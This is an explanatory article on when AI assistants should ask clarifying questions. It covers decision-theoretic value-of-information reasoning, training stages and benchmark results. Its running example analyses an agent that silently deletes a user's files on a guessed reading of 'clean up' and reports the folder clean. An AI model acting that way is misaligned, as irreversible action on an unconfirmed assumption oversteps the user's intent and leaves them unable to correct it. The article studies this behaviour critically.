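# Clarifying questions in AI assistants, and whether training on benchmark scores suppresses them

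## What a clarifying question is and how assistants are trained

A clarifying question is one that an assistant asks its user to settle what a request means or to get information the user left out. AI assistants built on large language models often go ahead without asking. One common explanation is that developers train these models by rewarding them for solving tasks that never leave anything to clarify. Whether this is right depends on what counts as asking and what the training consists of.

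Suppose a user tells an agent (a language model that can run commands and change files as well as write replies) to "clean up the old reports folder". The folder holds about three hundred files. Cleaning up could mean moving them to an archive, or it could mean deleting them. The agent can do any of the following:

- Look in its environment. A note inside the folder, or a similar folder that the user tidied last year, may show which reading is right.
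- Ask: "Do you want me to archive these reports or delete them?"
- State an assumption and go on: "I took this to mean archive, so I have moved everything from before 2024."
- Cover several readings, for instance by drawing up one list for archiving and one for deletion and leaving the choice to the user.
- Abstain, which here means replying that the instruction is unclear and leaving the folder alone.
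- Guess silently: delete the files and report that the folder is clean.

When an assistant guesses what a user meant, it can state its assumption in as little as one sentence, so the user knows there is something to check.

Researchers divide this list differently. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider three responses (guessing, answering several interpretations, and asking) and argue that none is always best. For example, several interpretations are tiresome to hear read aloud, and some users dislike long exchanges. One of their test queries is how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which an assistant can answer by giving both the men's and the women's figures. In the folder example, an assistant can't cover both interpretations, because it can't both delete a file and keep it. *How Specific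 Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a question at length and write up the result, sorts responses into those that ask, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of noticing a gap. The last category would also include an agent that noticed the gap but didn't mention it.

Neither scheme accounts for looking for the answer before asking, which matters a good deal once an assistant can open files. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents know when to ask for help. It uses the term "selective escalation" for recognising in the middle of a task that neither exploration nor inference will supply the missing information, and only then asking a person. By that standard, an agent that asks about the folder before opening it has asked too early.

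### What a request can leave open

Trinh and colleagues distinguish three types of gap. Information is missing when a task needs a value that it does not contain, as when a user wants a count of "quick pit stops" from a racing database but gives no threshold for "quick". A request is ambiguous when it has several valid readings, as with a request about the Middle East, since people disagree about which countries belong to it. Information is contradictory when instructions cannot all be followed, as when a request for statistics on northern California schools also names southern ones. The folder example can include all three types. "Clean up" is ambiguous, and the age at which a report becomes "old" is missing. If the user says to delete everything but a policy note in the folder says to keep financial reports for seven years, the instructions also contradict each other. Annotators planted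 1,131 gaps in the benchmark's 300 tasks, of which 42% were missing information, 36% ambiguities and 22% contradictions. The designers controlled that mix, so it does not show how often each type occurs in real requests.

In the broad sense, a task is underspecified if it has a gap of any of these types. *LHAW* (2026), which concerns long tasks for agents, and *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) use the word more narrowly, for missing information only, and treat ambiguity separately. The second paper does so because ambiguity tends to be noticeable from the competing readings in the request, whereas nothing in the request marks a missing fact, so a model can fill in a value without noticing that it was missing.

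The evidence from HiL-Bench supports about half of this. Trinh and colleagues gave one model, Claude Opus 4.6, the text of the database tasks and a tool for asking questions, but no access to the databases. It uncovered 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access. The rate dropped least for contradictions, since both conflicting statements often appear in the text. But it dropped for ambiguous requests as well as for missing information, so ambiguity can also be hidden from a model that sees only the text. For example, "old reports" seems clear until the agent opens the folder and finds that each file has a creation date and a quite different date of last use. The benchmark deliberately uses gaps that surface during the work, so the effect is probably milder for everyday requests.

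Many gaps do not matter. *LHAW* classifies them by running agents on the incomplete task and comparing the results. A gap is "outcome-critical" if agents consistently fail without the missing information. Other gaps only make the results differ, and some are benign. In the folder example, not knowing whether to archive or delete is outcome-critical, while not knowing what to name the archive directory is probably benign.

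### Asking back in human conversation

Psychologists who study conversation treat asking back as a normal part of it. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that speakers have to keep adding to their common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share and take each other to share. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. On this account, Alan had not succeeded in asking his question until he confirmed what Barbara had heard. How much people check depends on what is at stake. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, write that people try to reach the shared belief that the listener has understood "well enough for current purposes". An agent about to delete files presumably needs a higher standard than one suggesting a film.

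Clark and Brennan also observe that people try to limit the combined effort of speaker and listener, so a speaker will often say something rough and count on the listener to help finish it. A vague request is therefore a sensible way to start, provided the listener asks about what is unclear. Clark and Brennan add that people usually take a fitting next step as good evidence that the listener understood. An assistant that starts work immediately will therefore seem to have understood the request, whether or not it has.

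Librarians ask clarifying questions as a professional practice called the "reference interview", which Goldin (2026), in *Why Librarians Ask Before They Answer*, traces to an 1876 paper by Samuel Swett Green, a librarian in Worcester, Massachusetts. In 1968 the information scientist Robert Taylor wrote that people bring librarians a "compromised need", a question trimmed to what they think the library can handle. Taylor's librarians found that people often could not define what they wanted but could say why they wanted it. This suggests that "What is the cleanup for?" is a better question about the folder than "archive or delete?". If the user answers that the disk is full, or that auditors are coming on Monday, the agent can fill several gaps at once.

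### Which questions clarify

A follow-up question looks much like a clarifying one. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. A clarification guards against misunderstanding something the speaker has already said, while a follow-up accepts what the speaker said and seeks more. To tell them apart, they recommend the "O.K." test, which puts "O.K." in front of the question. If the result sounds awkward, the question is probably a clarification. For example, if someone says that there are only two people in the class, "O.K., two people?" is an odd reply, so "Two people?" is probably a clarification. When a sergeant reports an accident, "O.K. Who is hurt?" sounds fine, so "Who is hurt?" is a follow-up. They credit the test to Benotti and Blackburn (2021), who adapted it from earlier work by Gabsdil in *A recipe for annotating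 grounded clarifications*.

The simple test gives the wrong answer for the folder example. "O.K. Should I archive them or delete them?" sounds normal, even though the question is a clarifying one. Benotti and Blackburn ran into the same problem with a man who answers route directions with "Ok. So you want me to go above the carpenter?" They attribute this to the ambiguity of "O.K.", which can mean anything from "I heard you" to "I did it". So they replace it with evidence of understanding at the highest level, which for an instruction means having carried it out. "O.K., I've cleaned up the folder. Did you want the files archived or deleted?" is absurd, which shows that the question is a clarification.

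The boundary also makes measurement harder. When Shaikh and colleagues had GPT-4 label utterances without examples, it often confused the two kinds of question and scored 0.40 out of 1 on clarifications. With a few worked examples, it scored 0.85. So two studies that report how often assistants "ask" may be counting different things.

Requests for permission differ from clarifying questions. An assistant that says "I am about to delete 312 files. Go ahead?" assumes that it knows what the user means and asks for authority to act, although a user who replies "no, archive them" also clarifies the meaning. In a refusal, such as "I won't delete files that the retention policy covers", the assistant asks for nothing. Abstention is closer to asking, because an assistant that says "I can't tell which files you mean" identifies the missing information, and a cooperative user will supply it. But the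 assistant hasn't asked a question, so a study that counts abstentions measures something broader than asking.

### The stages of training

Developers usually train an assistant in four stages. In the first, pretraining, a network learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. OpenAI co-founder Sutskever says in Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever* that nobody has to think hard about which data to use at this stage, because they use all of it. The pretraining text includes many people asking each other what they mean, so a pretrained model can write a clarifying question. But it has no particular tendency to ask users one, since it does not yet behave as an assistant.

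Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to act as an assistant. Developers show the model requests paired with good responses, and it learns to imitate those responses. If nearly all of them are answers, the model learns to answer rather than ask clarifying questions.

The next stage is preference optimisation, whose best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate responses, and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer, often using a second model that predicts their judgements. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, a post on how to test assistants over longer exchanges, argues that this stage discourages questions because raters judge each response in isolation, never see the better answer that a question would have led to, and so favour the immediate solution. That argument is based on incentives, but Shaikh and colleagues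 tested the stage directly, and their results also suggest that it discourages questions.

The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes it as RLHF with a scoring function in place of the model of human judgement. The function returns 1 when the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the task is to add up the prime numbers below 20, a short program extracts the final figure from the response and compares it with 77. If the task is to write a function, the program runs unit tests, which are small checks that a given input produces the right output. During training, the model produces several answers to each of many questions, and the algorithm adjusts it towards the correct ones. This repeats on the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times, whereas SFT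 makes one or two passes over its data. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, scores each attempt against the average of its group, so the model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt gets the same score.

This training makes whatever tends to accompany a correct answer more frequent. A response that is only a question contains no final answer for the program to find.

OpenAI's o1, in late 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, in January 2025, were the first successes of this kind of training, and the rest of the industry soon followed. The order of the stages varies between developers. Lambert notes that some models skip large-scale RLVR and learn by imitating the outputs of a model that went through it. Habits that RLVR instils may therefore appear in models that had little of it.

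### Benchmarks and training tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. A training task has the same two parts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for the research organisation Epoch AI, describe it as a prompt that sets an objective and a grader that determines whether the model met it. Developers use the score on a training task to change the model, whereas they use a benchmark score only to measure it. Brown (2025), in *RL Environments at Scale*, recommends building the same materials for both evaluation and training: a harness (the software that gives the model its tools), a set of tasks and a set of rewards. The worry about "training on benchmark scores" is that developers train models on large numbers of tasks built like those in benchmarks, which need not include the test questions themselves.

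Trinh and colleagues find that the standard coding and database benchmarks share three features: the prompt specifies everything, the model gets one attempt and can't go back to the user, and a program scores the result. They point out that on these benchmarks, an agent that makes a lucky guess about a missing detail scores the same as one that would have asked about it.

Convenience explains much of it. A program can only score a result if someone has decided beforehand what the right result is. To turn the folder into a training task, a developer would write a check that the files are now in the archive. The developer would then have to put "move them to the archive" into the prompt, which leaves the model nothing to ask about, or else fail models for a choice that nobody explained to them. Questions also need someone to answer them in every one of many thousands of attempts. A contributor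 to the forum thread *Why don’t LLM’s ask clarifying questions?* made a similar point informally, saying that single-turn reinforcement is a lot easier and that it is hard to judge whether a reply that only asks a question will prove helpful. The person who had started the thread was unconvinced, because conversations become far less useful unless the model happens to guess right. Both points can be true, since the replies that are easiest to score may not be the ones that help users.

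Developers may also imitate benchmarks when they build training tasks. Sutskever told Patel he believes, partly from hearsay, that companies want their models to look good on evaluations at release, and that the teams who build training tasks take inspiration from those evaluations, perhaps without meaning to. But training tasks may already be becoming less like benchmarks. Barber and Denain report that benchmarks are typically single-turn, but that their interviewees saw growing interest in training environments that include several turns with a user.

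### The strong and the weak form of the hypothesis

People often conflate two forms of the claim that this training makes assistants guess. In the strong form, RLVR on fully specified, automatically scored tasks causes models to ask clarifying questions less often than they did before. If so, a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from after that stage should ask about a smaller share of the same unclear requests than one from before it. In the weak form, the training merely fails to teach models to ask, so that share stays about the same while the model gets better at nearly everything else.

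Trinh and colleagues lean towards the weak form. They call judging when to ask "undertrained rather than untrainable", and observe that neither task scores nor preference ratings penalise an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. Sutskever suggested to Patel that reinforcement learning may make models "a little too single-minded", which is closer to the strong form. But he was explaining why a coding model brings back a bug it has just fixed, and he called the idea whimsical.

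The weak and strong forms call for different fixes. If the weak form is true, developers can add tasks that reward good questions and leave the rest of their training alone. If the strong form is true, each further batch of ordinary tasks makes assistants less likely to ask, and developers would have to change those tasks or keep counteracting their effect. In 2023, a year before RLVR came into wide use, Shaikh and colleagues documented assistants that seldom asked for clarification, so RLVR cannot have created the problem. The strong form still needs evidence that RLVR made it worse.

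## When a question is worth asking

Assistants that seldom ask are at fault only if they pass over questions that were worth asking. Decision theorists worked out a standard for this in the 1960s: a fact is worth as much as knowing it improves the expected result of what one does next. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply that standard to agents built on language models. Their agent holds a probability for each thing the user might mean and a utility (a number for how good the result is) for each action under each meaning. If it acts at once, it takes the action with the highest average utility, max E[U]. If it could first learn what the user means, it would take the best action for each meaning, and the average of those results is E[max U]. It should ask when

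E[max U] − max E[U] > the cost of the question.

This assumes that the answer removes all uncertainty. If it removes only some, the first term becomes the expected utility of the best action after each possible answer, averaged over the answers.

Suppose a user wants the old reports folder cleaned up, and the agent thinks the user means archive with probability 0.7 and delete with probability 0.3. The right action is worth 10. Archiving files that the user wanted deleted is worth 6, since the user can still delete them. Deleting files that the user wanted to keep is worth −50, and asking a question subtracts 1.

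| | User means archive (0.7) | User means delete (0.3) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Archive without asking | 10 | 6 | 8.8 |
| Delete without asking | −50 | 10 | −32 |
| Ask, then act | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Asking gains only 0.2 over archiving without asking. Now suppose that a needless archive also scores −50, perhaps because the reports list salaries and the archive is a shared drive. Archiving without asking is then worth −8, while asking is still worth 9, so asking gains 17. The agent is no less sure than before, and only the penalty for a mistake has changed. Questions are less valuable when the default action is reversible, so an agent that moves deleted files to a recycle bin has less reason to ask than one that erases them.

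With the payoffs in the table, the agent should archive without asking once it is more than 75% sure that the user means archive, but it should delete without asking only if it is more than 98.3% sure that the user means delete. At 98%, deleting is worth 8.8, and asking first gains the same 0.2 as before. An agent with a fixed rule such as "ask when less than 90% confident" would ask too often about archiving and too rarely about deleting. Dong and colleagues compared their value-of-information agent with baselines that included agents that kept asking until their confidence passed a threshold, using guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendation and online shopping. Even when the researchers tuned the baselines by hand, the value-of-information agent matched or beat the best of them in 18 of 20 conditions.

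Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, had already replaced the single threshold with two. His example is LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. A text classifier estimated the probability that the user wanted this help, and LookOut then did nothing, asked, or filled in an appointment. If B is the benefit of giving help the user wants and H is the harm of giving help the user doesn't want, acting is better than doing nothing once the probability exceeds H/(H+B). An unwanted question usually annoys the user less than an unwanted action, but asking first delays help the user wants. Asking is therefore usually best at intermediate probabilities, with one threshold between doing nothing and asking and a higher one between asking and acting.

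Both can change with the user's situation. The system needs more confidence before it acts when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted window does more harm then. It needs less when the user is in a hurry, because missing help does more harm. Horvitz also recommends "doing less" under uncertainty, but doing it correctly. If LookOut could not determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. Archiving in the folder example is roughly the same approach.

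### Questions to leave out

The same arithmetic can rank questions. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) describes a forum post by a user, Terry, who wants help with environment variables on the Ubuntu operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good reply. Asking for the make of Terry's wifi card is a bad one, since the answer is unlikely to help. Asking whether Terry runs one exact release, kernel and processor architecture is also a mistake, because the likely answers, "No" and "I do not know", give little help.

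Rao and Daumé score each question by its expected value of perfect information (EVPI). For every possible answer, they multiply the probability of getting it by the usefulness of the post with that answer added, then sum the results. To estimate both quantities, they trained neural networks on 77,097 StackExchange posts, each with a reader's question and the poster's answer. For a new post, their system collects the questions asked under ten similar posts and ranks them.

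In a test of the EVPI formula, pairs of experts chose the best of ten candidate questions for each of 500 posts. The system's top choice matched at least one expert's choice in 27.7% of cases, against 25.2% for a comparable network without the EVPI calculation and 17.5% for a random order. The neural models no longer differed significantly once the question that a reader had originally asked was removed, so the test supports the formula only modestly. The experts barely agreed on the best question (0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), but agreed much better on which questions were acceptable (0.58). Avoiding useless questions therefore probably matters more than finding the single best one. The score also leaves out the burden of asking, so it can't determine whether to ask at all.

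In the case of Terry's wifi card, the answer would not change what the helper does. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that offer help unprompted, states more generally that an answer has no positive information value if it does not change the agent's beliefs, its authorisation or the value of its later actions. Authorisation is included because "Shall I go ahead?" can be worth asking even when the agent is sure what the user means. A change in beliefs alone does not make an answer valuable. Learning who wrote the old reports would change the agent's beliefs, but the answer has no value if the agent would archive the reports whoever wrote them.

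This matters because many systems choose questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty. If the agent thinks two colleagues equally likely to have written the reports, asking which one did yields one bit of information, while asking "archive or delete?" yields only 0.88 bits, so information gain favours the first question. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, criticise information gain because it doesn't depend on the task's reward. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests for this mistake by including hidden items that carry information about the situation but none about the decision, so an agent gains nothing by asking for them.

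An agent should also skip a question if looking for the answer is less trouble. *ToolGate* (2026), which concerns agents that call software tools, treats a tool call as a value-of-information problem too, so lookups and questions can be compared on the same scale. Suppose that opening the folder subtracts 0.1 from the payoff and has an even chance of turning up a note that settles the matter. Looking first, and asking only if there is no note, is worth 9.4, compared with 9 for asking straight away.

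*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that the project turned out to need. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project and could presumably have got the rest only from the user.

Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer either. Liu and colleagues give the example of a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that the timed-out payments had usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner hasn't noticed this, so an agent couldn't have learned it by asking what the module should do. In the folder example, if the user might reply "I don't know", the question is worth asking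 only when the chance of a proper answer is above 83%.

A question can also be too hard for the person answering. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) concerns robots that learn what people want by showing them two movements and asking which is better. The pair that would rule out the most wrong guesses about what someone wants may look identical to that person. People may also still be working out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this situation and points out that methods which assume people act on settled preferences can fail in it. A user who can't describe a tidy folder in advance may recognise one on sight, so a draft could be more useful than a question.

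### Requests as evidence

In LookOut, a designer had to build in the comparison between asking and acting. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game, in which the reason to ask follows from the goal itself. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that only the human can observe. Both start out knowing how likely each value of θ is. The robot does well only by serving preferences that it doesn't yet know, so it has an incentive to learn about them without a separate reward for asking. For example, a robot learning to make coffee might ask what the button with the steam symbol is for.

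In such a game, whatever the human says or does is evidence about θ. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A person who values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49 would, if working alone, make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that sees two staples will infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore does better by choosing an action for what it tells the robot. A request such as "clean up" is evidence too, and an assistant that treats the words as its whole objective ignores what it could infer from the folder, the user's habits and the user's choice of words.

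Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2022), in *Assistance with large language models*, credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with the further observations that these agents ask only about preferences relevant to the current task and that they try to keep options open. Both fit the folder calculation. Preferences irrelevant to the task can't change the action, and archiving preserves a choice that deleting would remove.

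Solving these games is hard because the robot must plan over everything the human might want and predict how the human will respond. Early experiments had around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the game Minecraft, with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. Working with a simulated builder, it reduced the number of blocks the builder had to place or break from 200 to 158. The assistant could not ask questions, but it learned by watching and from corrections. After it built some walls one block too high and a person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others. An assistant that is uncertain about the user's goal therefore has a reason to get information in the easiest way, which need not be asking a question.

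*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects that the designer must now specify a prior over rewards instead of the reward itself. The prior is the probability the robot initially gives to each possible reward. If it rules out what the user wants, the robot has no reason to ask about it.

### Using the rule with imperfect estimates

An assistant that fails to notice a gap is in the same position. If deletion never occurs to it, it gives archiving a probability of 1, so any question appears to have zero value. Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw this failure when they trained GPT-3 to answer clear questions and ask for clarification of vague ones. The model failed to ask for clarification on 44.6% of the vague questions. Its training data held 12,311 clear questions answered directly and only 611 vague ones. With 611 of each, that failure rate fell to 7.1%, while the rate of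 needless questions rose from 1.2% to 12.2%. GPT-3 is a very old model, but the experiment shows how strongly the mix of training examples can affect whether a model asks.

An assistant that sees both readings of a request still has to estimate how likely each one is. Dong and colleagues prompt the language model to write out its probabilities. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model propose several possible intentions and score how well each fits the conversation. Overconfidence in these estimates can do more harm than too much doubt. Suppose the agent deletes the reports because it is 99% sure the user wants that, when the evidence supports only 90%. Deleting is then worth 4, and asking would have been worth 9. An agent that is too doubtful wastes at most one question. So an agent with reason to distrust its own probabilities should lean towards asking before it does anything irreversible.

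Even rough estimates may be useful. On a household planning task, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences with about a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to ask, which satisfied 44%. It also did about 6 points better than always asking. However, language models played the users, so the test didn't account for people getting tired of answering.

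An assistant cannot see how much a question will disrupt a real user. A question that takes ten seconds to answer while the user is at the keyboard can hold up a job overnight if the user has gone home. Horvitz let LookOut's users set the utilities, or set the thresholds directly. He also measured how long people spent on a message before they opened the calendar. They spent longer on longer messages, up to a limit, so LookOut timed its offers to match. If a user ignored a question, LookOut waited a while, apologised and disappeared.

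The trouble of answering small questions also adds up. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ways to tailor answers to new users in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*. In their tests, 20 to 30 criteria could apply to a task, such as how much detail to give, but the average user cared about only two to four of them. Even if an assistant narrows the list to 15 and three of those matter, a question about a randomly picked criterion has only a one in five chance of hitting one that matters. If a hit is worth 3 points to the user and the trouble of answering any question takes away 1, the average question gains 0.6 points and loses 1. Bose and colleagues get more out of each answer by learning which preferences go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too.

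The burden of asking may also grow with each question. Suppose an agent finds ten gaps, each worth 1.2, like the one in the folder. If every question has a burden of 1, the agent would ask about all ten. If the burden starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 with each question, only the first two are worth asking.

An agent that evaluates each question separately can also ask too little. Suppose it would delete the reports only if it knew both that the auditors had finished and that nobody else used the files. Neither answer alone would change its action, so each question has a value of zero on its own. The methods of Dong and colleagues and of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues both look just one question ahead, so an agent using either method would ask neither question. Asking what the cleanup is for, as a librarian would, might answer both.

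### Asking or stating an assumption

An assistant can also state its assumption and go on, instead of asking or guessing silently. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that earlier work on clarification generally treats the conversation as over once the assistant has acted. They let the user reply with a correction, and they add the expected benefit of that correction, minus a penalty for making it, to the value of acting. On ambiguous factual questions, asking often had no estimated benefit over answering and being corrected.

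The folder example shows why. Suppose the agent archives the reports and tells the user it did. Suppose also that reading this sentence subtracts 0.2 from the value, and that making a correction subtracts 1, the same as answering a question. If the user always spots a wrong assumption, this approach is worth 9.5, compared with 9 for asking and 8.8 for archiving silently. It beats asking because the user has to make a correction only in the 30% of cases where the agent was wrong, but would have to answer a question every time. If the user spots only half of the wrong assumptions, the value drops to 9.05, and if they spot fewer than about 44%, asking is better. That could easily happen when the statement is in the last paragraph of a long report.

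The result is different for deletion. If the agent is 98% sure that the user wants the files gone, deleting them silently is worth 8.8, the same as archiving silently at 70%. Telling the user afterwards can't bring the files back and only gives them something more to read, which lowers the value to 8.6. The agent should ask before deleting. Announcing the deletion and waiting for a reply before going ahead amounts to asking.

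A question stops the work until the user replies, which is a reason to state an assumption and continue when the user is away. But the longer an agent builds on a wrong assumption, the more it has to redo. On a job of several hours, a question about the first step can therefore be worth the interruption even if every file is recoverable.

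## What asking gains and where it fails

The payoffs in the folder example were invented. To measure how much asking helps in practice, researchers give a model the same tasks with and without someone to ask. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with paid software work in *SWE-Clar*. They took 100 jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each with at least $4,000 in total payments, and rebuilt them so that a coding agent could do them on a local machine. The agent gets an incomplete request and a folder of starting files. It can ask a client as many questions as it likes. The client is played by the model GPT-5.6 Luna, which has the complete requirements. Once the agent decides it knows enough, the conversation ends and it writes the software alone. It passes the job only if the software passes every acceptance test.

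For two models, the researchers also ran the same jobs with no client to ask, and again with the complete requirements provided at the start.

| | No client | After asking | Complete requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna: jobs passed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna: single requirements met | 37.5% | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash: jobs passed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash: single requirements met | 36.0% | 77.8% | 91.1% |

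Asking raised the share of jobs passed by 43 percentage points for Luna (95% confidence interval 33 to 53) and by 34 points for GLM-5.3 Flash (25 to 43). Since the models and the jobs stayed the same, the difference comes from access to the client. The gains are this large partly because a job has about five requirements and missing one fails the whole job. Luna's pass rate rose eightfold, while the share of individual requirements it met roughly doubled. The tests also depend on details such as how to start the program and what format its output takes. An agent without a client has to guess these unless the files show them, even though a real client might have accepted several versions. The agents had instructions to ask, so the experiment measures how much asking helps a model that does it, not whether models ask unprompted.

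Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between having no client and having complete requirements for Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Much of the remaining gap seems to come from requirements the client never fully stated. Excluding conversations of unusual length, the client had fully stated only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model, when the agent ended the conversation, although the agent could have asked more. Misunderstanding was a smaller problem than stopping early, since the models later explained fully stated requirements wrongly only 3% to 6% of the time.

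All nine models in the study took the standard version with a client, and their pass rates ranged from 39% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 67% for GPT-6 Astra. Each model also got a clarification score based on its answers to 512 questions about what the client wanted across the 100 jobs. It answered these in a separate run that started from the same conversation, and a judge model compared its answers with reference answers. Clarification scores and pass rates had a correlation of 0.89 across the nine models.

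The correlation can't show that better asking produces better software, because a more capable model would probably do better at both even if neither affected the other. The clarification score also measures more than asking, since Luna scored 41% without any client, using just the request and the files. With a client, Luna had the lowest clarification score of the nine and still passed more jobs than GLM-5.3 Flash. The models' code passed the tests for 86% to 91% of the requirements they explained correctly, against 34% to 68% of those they explained wrongly, but this doesn't establish causation either, because a requirement that is hard to explain may also be hard to build. The evidence that asking causes success is the comparison in the table, which covers only two of the weaker models. GPT-6 Astra might gain more from a client because it asks better questions, or less because it guesses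 better.

### How many questions

*Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared letting an agent decide when to stop asking questions with telling it how many to ask. In the tasks, a user asks for something from a database in ordinary words, such as a ranking of products without saying what to rank them by, and the agent writes the query in SQL, the standard database language. The main set has 171 requests with an average of 3.6 known gaps each. Claude Opus 4.8 played both the agent and the user. It got 22.8% of the requests right without interaction and 74.3% when it could ask freely. When it was told to ask a set number of questions before answering, it got 64.9% right with two questions and 88.9% with ten.

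When the agent chose how many questions to ask, it averaged 2.3, which was too few. Going from two questions to ten raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points per extra question. But the later questions were worse. With a target of ten, the agent asked about 4.8 questions about a known gap, 2.9 about something that made no difference and 1.8 that the simulated user couldn't answer. The extra accuracy is worth the added questions for figures that go to auditors, but not for a quick look at last week's sales. The experiment didn't penalize asking, so its results can't show when the agent should stop.

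The agent also dropped questions it had planned to ask. When the researchers told it to list its questions before asking them, it planned 4.1 on average and asked 3.3. After a few answers or a database lookup, it often became confident and went ahead without asking the rest. So the researchers built PlanPool, which keeps the list outside the model and accepts an answer only once the agent has asked or deliberately deleted every question on it. On the main set, this raised accuracy only from 79.5% to 81.3%. On a second set of 225 requests, the agent asked 3.6 questions per request with PlanPool and 2.0 when it asked freely, but accuracy was 67.1% either way.

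PlanPool reduced the number of lucky guesses. On the second set, the agent that asked freely answered correctly without asking about every gap in 35.6% of cases, compared with 19.1% for the agent with PlanPool. The same behaviour would have given a wrong answer to a user who wanted a different reading, which is a reason not to judge questions by accuracy alone.

The researchers kept only requests that the agent could solve once it had all the answers, which left 171 of 300 in one set and 225 of 600 in the other. This filter is sensible for comparing ways of asking, but it makes the gain from asking look larger than it would be on ordinary database work, where some queries fail however much the user explains.

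### Research reports on vague questions

A bad research report can be harder to catch than a wrong database query, which can fail a test, because the report can look sound and still answer a question the reader didn't have. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, three junior researchers put their own questions to a research agent and reworded them until they were satisfied. Of 203 first attempts, 176 lacked something that the final wording contained: the scope (such as a place, period or population), a precise technical term, or a preference about the answer. The study then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks and scored three agents' reports against what the full questions had asked for.

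Removing all three kinds of detail lowered scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Removing scope or terminology generally lowered scores more than removing preferences. The citations still supported the claims about as often as before. One question was about inhaling the drug tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of tonsil surgery, the agent DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood, a mistake that checking every reference in the report would not have revealed. Its score dropped from 0.83 to 0.42.

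No user answered questions in this experiment, so the drop is better read as an upper limit on what asking could recover. Part of the drop also comes from the scoring, since someone who wanted a general overview of the drug might have preferred the second report. The agents rarely asked the user anything. On the vaguest questions, the two agents trained specifically for research did so in at most 2% of runs, and GPT-5.4 did so in 13% to 18%.

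Reports were no better when agents stated their assumptions. For three of the four kinds of rewriting, quality fell more in runs where the agent stated its assumption than in runs where it showed no sign of noticing a gap. The researchers suggest this may be because agents stated assumptions mostly when a question was especially hard to interpret. Stated assumptions did well in the folder arithmetic, but that relied on a user who reads the assumption and corrects it, and here nobody did.

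### Early or late

An answer is less useful if it arrives after the work it would have changed. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly it loses value. They took 84 tasks with missing information and supplied that information partway through, in a message written as if the user had just remembered it. The message came after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of steps the same model needed with full instructions. For comparison, the models also did each task with full instructions and with the information never supplied.

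The clearest results come from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short jobs with software tools. When the instructions left out the goal, meaning what the agent should deliver, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded fell from 0.80 to 0.40. Supplying the goal 10% of the way through the run raised it to 0.78. Supplying it at 30% raised it only to 0.50, and by 70% the information no longer helped. Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, lost its value more slowly. Success was 0.46 when the agent received it at 10% of the run and 0.36 at both 30% and 50%, compared with 0.33 without it. The researchers attribute this to the fact that the goal affects every step, while an input affects only the steps that use it, and the agent can sometimes find the input by exploring.

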